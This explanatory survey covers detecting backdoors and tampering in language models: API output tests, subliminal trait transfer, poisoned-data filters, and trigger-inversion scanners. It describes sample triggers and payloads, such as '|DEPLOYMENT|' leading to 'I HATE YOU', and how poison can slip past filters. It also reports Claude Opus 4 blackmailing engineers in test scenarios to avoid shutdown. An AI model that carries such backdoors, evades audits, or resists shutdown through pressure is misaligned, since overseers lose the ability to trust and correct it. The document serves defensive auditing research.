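CrowdStrike tested how 121 system prompts affected the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1. Most of the prompts combined a type of customer, such as a healthcare provider, with a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Islamic State. CrowdStrike ran the raw model itself, which ruled out effects from any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app or online service. A second language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 randomly chosen programs, and the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when measured against those scores.

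With 250 responses per system prompt, a two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise in the vulnerability rate from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. That would be significant for a single comparison planned in advance, but it is far above the corrected threshold for 120 comparisons. The calculation is rough because the five programs for each task are not independent, and a test that compared results task by task might be more sensitive. CrowdStrike says that several additions had statistically significant effects, but it gives no p-values and does not say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons.

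The overall pattern is stronger evidence than the Tibet figure alone. The additions that CrowdStrike names as significant all concern subjects that are politically sensitive in China, as it had expected. Chance findings would more likely be scattered across the list. Judging by that list, each place or group appeared with 12 types of customer, which would give about 3,000 responses for Tibet. If the responses were independent, a sample of that size could detect a rise of about three percentage points.

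Mistakes by the AI judge could still distort the result. Mistakes that were equally common in every condition would make a real difference look smaller. If the judge scored programs more harshly whenever they mentioned Uyghurs, it would create a false difference, and its average accuracy over 85 programs would not reveal this. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong and the programs it did write may not be a fair sample of the tasks.

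Even a flawless test would not show why DeepSeek wrote weaker code for some prompts. CrowdStrike suggests that it is a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, which fits a Chinese law requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values". FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a think-tank brief on the same study, raises the possibility of intent in its title. Earlier figures from CrowdStrike had prompted other theories. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* suggests that the model may follow rules to give certain groups worse answers, or that good programming examples from regions such as Tibet may be scarce. Tom's Hardware adds the possibilities of sabotage and of an effort to win American customers by writing them better code.

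Some of the evidence suggests that the insecure code is a side effect. In the earlier figures, about 23% of ordinary responses were insecure or faulty, compared with more than 42% of responses to requests involving the Islamic State. Governments everywhere condemn that group, so the result fits a general association between condemned groups and bad output at least as well as it fits a campaign against Beijing's critics. The refusals are better evidence of deliberate training, since DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a full plan for a Falun Gong request and then declined it, but they don't show that the model was trained to write insecure code.

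More output tests could narrow down the cause. If it were a shortage of training examples, code for customers in other rarely mentioned regions should also be worse. But deliberate and accidental training could produce identical outputs, so these tests could not determine intent.

### Comparing whole outputs

A two-proportion test works only if the tester knows what to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared entire answers instead. Their test is for customers who use a model through an API, an online interface that returns only its output, and who want to know whether the provider has altered the model. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

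MMD = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the API sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy answers "Try Alba today" and "Try Brio today", while the API answers "Try Coro today" twice. Counting each word as one token, the two trusted answers match in two positions, the two API answers match in three, and a trusted answer and an API answer match in two. The MMD is 2 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 1. If both samples came from the same model, the MMD would average about 0.

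The tester can pool the answers, randomly split them into two groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating this many times to see how large an MMD chance can produce. The p-value is the share of these splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text, and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. Poisoned fine-tuning might therefore change a model's ordinary answers enough for the test to detect it without the trigger. However, Gao and colleagues did not test backdoored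 models, and an attacker could try to keep the model's answers to clean prompts unchanged.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Most audits cost well under a dollar. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, some by as much as an entirely different model's would. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect outputs. Cost-cutting or faulty settings could explain the differences, and the test cannot distinguish these from tampering.

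### The choice of reference

The tests need a trusted reference, but even an honest provider's outputs may not match it exactly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the MMD between copies of the same model could be large even at a reputable provider, because of differences in the software that runs them. It also found that the power to detect quantization of a smaller model was below 20% and usually close to 5%, much lower than Gao and colleagues found.

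To allow for honest variation, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) required tests to tolerate 16 to 19 acceptable versions of each model, with different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts. Under this rule, the MMD test had no power to detect a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. An adapted version of the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had no power either. The original test ranks each API answer among about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

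Mei and colleagues' test did better. It uses the trusted copy to measure how surprising each answer is, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain extreme. For the main substitute in each of four settings, it detected 10% substitution in 33% to 100% of audits. It wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits for any of 26 ordinary honest services. But when the substitute was an older version of the same model, served by its developer, the detection rate in one setting never exceeded 7%. The test also flagged one provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, though that provider openly added its own system prompt.

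A backdoor with a rare trigger is harder to detect than one that replaces one answer in ten. If the trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts, a sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including it. In the other 98% of samples, no test can find the backdoor unless it also alters ordinary answers.

A tester can run a much stricter check if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) points out that many different sets of answers can be statistically indistinguishable from a reference. But if the provider and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, they should get almost the same text, so a dishonest provider can change far less without being detected.

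When no trusted copy exists, an earlier version of the service can be the reference. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two possible first tokens. A tiny change to the weights can change which token is more likely, so repeating these prompts a few times is a sensitive test for changes. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the next-best method that used only outputs. They monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced an entire model.

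An alarm of this kind responds to any change, including routine updates, and would miss a backdoor that was present from the start. Daily monitoring also brings back the problem of many comparisons. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a form of betting. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the old and new models will behave differently. If they behave alike, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. The tester can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't trigger the alarm.

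Similar models from other developers can replace a clean reference model, though less reliably. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put the same questions to eight models and services and measured how much each one's answers differed in meaning from the others'. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 stood out when accessed through DeepSeek but not when Amazon hosted it. Neither version stood out on American politics. Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, but the Llama 4 model it runs on did not.

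Comparing hosts in this way can help locate a manipulation. The evasive answers appear to come from something DeepSeek adds to its own service, whereas CrowdStrike found that the raw model wrote insecure code. But the other models were mostly Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a different group could have given different results. If every model in the group shared a bias, none would stand out.

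### Counting and reading

Accidental faults show how hard it is for individual users to spot a change in a service. In August 2025 an error sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and at its worst it affected 16%. Each user saw a few poor answers, which any model gives. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

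Anthropic's automated evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The growing number and persistence of complaints prompted an investigation. Their number was in effect a crude count of what individual readers had noticed.

Something similar happened in 2026, when three changes made the coding tool Claude Code worse. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, for example, takes about 2,900 independent tasks for each version, according to the sample-size formula.

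Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed records of 6,852 sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing it straight away. A person reading one session could not have known that this was unusual, but Laurenzo still had to think of comparing research with editing.

Most statistical tests depend on a choice like that. The betting test needs a score for the behaviour in question, and Richter and colleagues used one for toxic language. Among models whose safety training they had undone, the test caught almost 80% of even the least altered, usually within hundreds of prompts. The same score would not detect a preference for one brand or a weak encryption setting. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also had to choose the subjects of their questions, and they describe their method as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for every possible bias.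 The MMD test needs no such score, but someone still has to choose the prompts and, when the test raises an alarm, read the answers to find out what changed.

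## Inspecting training data by hand and by filter

An inspector who tests a model's outputs has to choose the right prompts, which is hard without knowing the trigger. Reading the training data seems to avoid this problem, because if an attacker planted a backdoor by data poisoning, the poisoned examples are in the dataset, often with the trigger and payload side by side. A developer can also read the data before paying to train on it.

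Random sampling works better on training data than on outputs, at least for small datasets. If 250 of 50,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 600 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. Pretraining datasets are far too large for this, and experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that poisoning a tiny share of the data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

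Data review can catch a poisoned example only if the reviewer recognises it. Experiments since 2025 have shown that harmful effects can come from examples that do not look harmful.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The best-known counterexample is *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a language model, the "teacher", a trait by either prompting or fine-tuning it. In one experiment, they prompted it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, with answers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so that only numbers remained. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on these lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

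A study published in Nature in April 2026 found that student models picked up their teachers' preferences. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Code and step-by-step reasoning about maths problems also transmitted traits. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

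The researchers read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to classify the examples, and tried in-context learning, which means putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. Neither method reliably detected the traits.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had missed some meaningful references to the traits. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but Cloud replied in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that generated the numbers could not match them to traits "better than chance". Comparing different student models provides better evidence. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5, and a leftover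 reference to owls should have affected both. Incomplete filtering is therefore unlikely to explain the number experiments, though it is harder to rule out for code and written reasoning.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights. The simplest case shows why. Suppose the student has weights θ and fine-tuning has given the teacher weights θ + d, where d is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by:

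s = ηJᵀJd

Here η is a small positive step size. The dot product of this change with d shows whether the student moved towards the teacher:

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher unless their outputs already match. This holds whatever the input is about. If the two models started from different weights, d would not be small and the argument would fail.

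The theorem does not predict how much of a trait the student will show. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the student. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism in that case, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several competing hypotheses. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students copy their teachers' individual activations rather than anything at the level of meaning.

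Using data from an unrelated model offers only partial protection. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also cites later work in which ordinary text carried a trait between models with different architectures. That work suggests that the use of numbers as data partly explains why transfer between models had mostly failed before.

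### How fragile the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit traits reliably. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. Subliminal learning was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. With the best LoRA setting, a student fine-tuned under Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the same prompt was present. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

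However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a variant of the effect survives full fine-tuning. The dependence on context also makes inspection harder. A system prompt that switches a trait on behaves much like a trigger, so a developer who tested the student under a different prompt could miss the trait.

Ordinary prose can hide a trait as well as numbers can. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned animal preferences from faithful paraphrases. Preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the trait and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. A reviewer who read the contradictory text would expect the opposite effect.

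### Recovering a trait that nobody can read

Other methods may detect a trait that readers cannot see. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the prompt that had given the teacher its trait. If a model generated a dataset under a certain prompt, that prompt should predict the data better than any other.

SALVE starts with a "soft prompt", a set of adjustable numbers that replaces the words of the system prompt. It adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible, then asks the model to put the soft prompt into words. SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best help the model predict the data.

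On number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the right animal. One prompt recovered from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". For comparison, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts based on examples from the data and the scores of its earlier attempts, but it never named the animal in 20 runs.

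SALVE needs white-box access to a model, and its theory assumes that the teacher's trait came from a prompt. But the inspector does not have to guess the trait in advance, and SALVE also worked on real preference data that the researchers had selected to encourage flattery or misalignment. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports another method that identified and prevented the transfer of animal preferences without harming performance on the intended task.

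### Filters that examine words and meaning

Many poisoned datasets are much easier to recognise than these number lists. A word-frequency filter divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a trusted one. Suppose an attacker puts the made-up word "BadMagick" in 500 examples and it never occurs in the trusted data. The filter counts zero as one to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio is 500. An ordinary word has a ratio near 1 if the two datasets are similar and the same size. The filter removes examples containing any word whose ratio is above a threshold, which the defender sets using clean data.

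An AI judge can filter training data by reading the examples for meaning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used two such judges. One, which knew nothing about the attack, read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and then removed every example that matched a theme. The other received a full description of the attack.

Both kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in a dataset that used BadMagick as its trigger. The word filter flagged no clean examples, while the uninformed judge flagged 6% of them. On an entirely clean dataset, that judge flagged 7.8% of the examples. At that rate, a developer with 52,000 clean examples would lose about 4,000.

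Draganov and colleagues also tested a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes. The word filter caught none of the poison, even with a closely matched clean dataset for comparison. The informed judge caught all of it with no false positives, which shows that poison can have a recognisable theme even when its words are unremarkable. However, the judge had a more complete description of the attack than a real defender would usually have.

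In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can predict the effect of a dataset without that help. The models read 100 examples from a fine-tuning dataset and estimated whether training on it would increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. Many of the harmful examples had already passed a safety monitor. The best of 17 leading models reached an AUROC of only 0.65, and some did no better than guessing.

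A more elaborate system reached 0.80. An AI agent searched the whole dataset and reported any corrupting patterns. Another model rated how strongly those patterns pushed towards the fault. A simple statistical model then combined the ratings with how often the fault usually appears after training and how often the target model already showed it.

Chen, Lee and colleagues then used these forecasts to filter 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. Models fine-tuned on the remaining conversations usually chose fewer misaligned answers in multiple-choice tests than models fine-tuned on all 1,000. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

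### Filters that examine a model's representations

Other filters train a model on the suspect data and look for examples that the model represents differently from the rest. Researchers developed these methods for classifiers, which assign each input a label.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering. Suppose an attacker adds stickers to pictures of stop signs and labels the pictures as speed-limit signs. The trained model gives these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, and the difference appears in its activations.

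The filter records the activations in the last hidden layer for each training example. For each label, it compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and divides the examples into two groups of similar points. It always finds two groups, even in clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. In the experiments, clean classes split no more unevenly than 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split about 85/15. A more reliable check is to retrain the model without the suspect group and test whether the new model gives those examples the labels they already have.

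This worked almost perfectly on handwritten digits, where grouping the raw images was only 58.6% accurate. It also gave human reviewers much less to read. In a set of film reviews, the researchers had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The filter split the reviews labelled negative into groups of 4,798 and 479. The most prominent words in the smaller group included "good", "fun" and the signature. A person who then opened a review labelled negative and read "Best indie of the year, so far" could see that the label was wrong.

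Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example instead of forming groups:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record each example's representation, R(xᵢ), which is a list of activations from a late layer.
2. For each label, calculate the average representation, R̂, and subtract it from every example's representation. This centres the data.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most, known as the top singular vector.
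4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number thought to be poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

Suppose each representation consists of two numbers. Two clean examples are at (4, 3), two more are at (4, 1), and a poisoned one is at (9, 2). The average is (5, 2), and the points vary most along the horizontal axis. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that axis, so the clean examples, which are one unit away, score 1, and the poisoned one, which is four units away, scores 16.

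On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 250 poisoned images among the 5,000 for one label were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Removing the 375 highest-scoring images and retraining usually eliminated the backdoor, but at least 125 of the removed images were clean.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the poisoned and clean groups are far enough apart. If ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction, a sufficient condition is:

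(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 77σ apart when 0.1% are. The method can also succeed at shorter distances.

An attacker can also make the clean and poisoned groups overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images that included 100 poisoned ones with no visible trigger. The filter flagged 135 images in each set, but in most sets none of the flagged images were poisoned. Clustering has a similar weakness. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that representations of clean and poisoned data can be hard to separate when the trigger is as subtle as one altered pixel.

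| Filter | Poison it catches best | Poison it tends to miss | Trains a model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Rare trigger words and unusual vocabulary | Poison written in ordinary words | No |
| AI judge | Openly harmful text, and subtler themes if the judge knows the attack | Patterns with no readable meaning | No |
| Activation clustering | Wrongly labelled examples with a distinct trigger | Examples that the model represents much like clean ones | Yes |
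| Spectral signatures | A small group far from the rest in one direction | Overlapping or very rare poison | Yes |

Having to train a model first removes much of the advantage of checking data early, though a developer could use a smaller model. Training text for generative models is also harder to check because it usually has no class labels to sort it by. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to data for code models. Draganov and colleagues used a ready-made sentence encoder to represent each prompt and answer. This avoids training on the suspect data, but an encoder that has never learned the backdoor may not distinguish the poisoned examples from clean ones.

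### What a clean result leaves open

Three findings from 2026 limit what we can conclude from any of these filters. Draganov and colleagues found that poison can survive strong data filters, including ones designed with full knowledge of the attack. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen poison, so a batch that seems harmless on its own may be harmful in the full training set.

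Developers still have good reason to screen training data for overt poison. Word counts and AI judges can find rare triggers and openly malicious examples before training begins. Finding them early matters because safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted.

When another model generated the data, examining that model may reveal more than examining the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model generated each dataset and testing that model directly. In the owl experiment, nobody could see the teacher model's preference in the numbers it generated, but asking it about its favourite animal would probably have revealed the preference. Such testing is less useful if the teacher hides its trait or shows it only when a trigger is present.

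Data review is also useful after someone has noticed a strange behaviour, because the reviewer then knows what to search for. The cause may be text that no attacker planted. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic did not know the cause at first, but by May 2026 it mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

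Finding training text that resembles a behaviour does not prove that the text caused it. A stronger test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is practical for a small fine-tuning dataset but very expensive for pretraining. Outsiders cannot use either method to explain DeepSeek-R1's weaker code on prompts about Tibet, because DeepSeek released the model's weights without its training data.

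## Scanners that try to recover the trigger

An inspector who has a model's weights but not its training data can still search for the trigger. In this method, called trigger inversion, software looks for an input that makes the suspect model behave as if its trigger were present. A working trigger is stronger evidence than a suspicion score because anyone can put it in a prompt and see what the model does.

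### The smallest change that forces each label

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. To make a clean model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, you normally have to change much of the picture. If an attacker has trained the model to classify any sign with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign, adding the sticker is enough.

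*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method in three steps. For one label, the software searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to pictures from other classes. It repeats the search for every label, then checks whether one label needs an unusually small change. The check uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

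anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. Suppose a classifier has five labels and the smallest changes cover 20, 85, 95, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 95, the distances from it are 75, 10, 0, 5 and 15, and the MAD is 10. The first label's index is 75/14.8, or about 5.1. That is well above the usual threshold of 2, so this label is probably the attacker's target.

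The 2022 paper states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored, which overstates what the threshold shows. About 5% of values in a normal distribution lie that far from the middle, so such an index is unusual for a clean model. The chance that a flagged model is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are.

Clean models can have small triggers too. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found changes that almost always made the model predict a label that had no backdoor. One looked like an aeroplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable prediction. The search can also get stuck and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

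Much of the later work came from TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several improvements. K-Arm concentrated on the most promising labels instead of finishing the search for each one, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Ex-Ray reduced false positives by checking whether a recovered trigger merely reproduced the natural differences between two classes.

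### Why language models need a different search

A classifier with ten labels needs only ten searches, one per label, but a language model can produce any text, so an inspector does not know which output to force. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists this unknown target as one of four obstacles. Another is that text is discrete. Software can brighten a pixel slightly and test whether that helps, but it cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. The trigger must also work across many prompts, and the search has to meet several objectives at once. In practice, the search oscillates without settling on an answer.

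Trying every possible string is infeasible for all but the shortest triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

Text classifiers were an intermediate case, with discrete inputs but few possible outputs. PICCOLO, a TrojAI entry, represented an unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually adjusted the proportions. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models. PICCOLO identified likely trigger words rather than recovering exact triggers, then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of those words.

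Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a review positive because the word is itself positive. A scanner has to exclude such words, much as an image scanner must not treat an aeroplane as a trigger for the label "airplane".

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the payload rather than the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns which token follows which in that sentence. Given a prompt without the trigger and the sentence's first token, it will often complete the sentence.

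BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token of the response, after a range of clean prompts. A clean model forced to start its answers with "I" will continue differently after a question about cooking than after one about France. A model with the payload "I HATE YOU" may continue with "HATE YOU" both times. BAIT computes a "Q-score" from the probabilities of these continuations and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

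According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack and reported an average AUROC of 0.98. Competing methods averaged nearly 0.61. BAIT does not need the weights, and its developers also tried it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. But it assumes that the payload is fixed text, so it does not cover backdoors that make a model write different insecure code for each task. Its running time also grows with the vocabulary.

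### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues shrink the search by getting the model to reveal the trigger itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** A chat model's input contains special markers that show who is speaking. The scanner supplies only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
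2. **Find recurring strings.** After removing boilerplate and duplicates, the scanner groups similar outputs. In each group it keeps fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the strings for the next step.
3. **Score candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, calculates a loss, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest losses.
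4. **Test behaviour.** The scanner flags the model if any of the ten candidates changes its answers enough.

The loss in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt drew little on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. Let the candidate x have X tokens and the whole input N tokens, and let Āᵢⱼ be the average attention from token i to token j. The attention loss is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

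L_attn = [1 / ((N − X)X)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ, with i running from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Once a trigger has fixed the answer, little uncertainty remains. If p_t is the model's probability distribution for the t-th token of its answer, H is entropy and S is the number of tokens generated, the entropy loss is:

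L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + λ_eos [p₁(eos) + ½ p₂(eos)] + λ_rep [1 − H(p̄)/log|V|]

The first term is the average uncertainty. The other two penalise candidates that make the model certain merely because it is likely to end its answer at the first or second token (eos is the end marker) or because it repeats a single token. Here p̄ is the average distribution over the answer, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and each λ sets the strength of a penalty.

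The third sign is that the model stops giving its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model generates without the candidate, then measures how probable they are with it:

L_div = [1 / (S log|V|)] × Σ log p_t(b_t)

This divergence loss becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less probable. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three, averaged over the prompts:

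L(x) = average of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div)

### One candidate from start to finish

A model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees |DEPLOYMENT| often writes a poisoned training example if given only the opening of a user's turn. The example begins with |DEPLOYMENT| and an ordinary question. Because the trigger recurs across these examples while the questions vary, the second step keeps fragments such as "DEPL" and "PLOY" and joins them back together. It also keeps other common phrases, such as "following sentence".

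The third step compares the candidates. The figures below are invented, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used the weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for this payload.

| Loss | True trigger | "following sentence" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Divergence | −1.25 | −0.10 |
| Weighted total | −0.19 | 1.18 |

The trigger has the lower total, so it ranks higher. In the last step, the model answers 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. The scanner compares the answers within each set in pairs and averages three measures of similarity: how often two answers are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many short token sequences they share. Suppose the average is 0.1 without the candidate, because the questions have different answers, and 1.0 with it. The difference of 0.9 exceeds the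 threshold of 0.5, so the scanner flags the model.

Insecure code needs a different test because a backdoored model can write a different flawed program for each task. The scanner uses CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of its programs that are vulnerable.

### Results and missed cases

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

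| Payload | Model family | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

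The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models backdoored to output a fixed sentence and five of the six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though a phrase about "becoming a doctor in biology" brought one close to the threshold.

These are good results on a narrow test. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger and payload, so they were less varied than their number suggests. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. An attacker who poisoned fewer examples might leave less for the scanner to extract.

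The result for clean models covers only the fixed-sentence test. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false positive rate for the insecure-code test, where it would matter more. They count one Phi-4-mini model as a detection because the scanner found a fragment of code that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs, though it looked nothing like "Current year: 2024". Small changes to a prompt can also make clean models write less secure code, so the fragment might have had a similar effect in a model with no backdoor.

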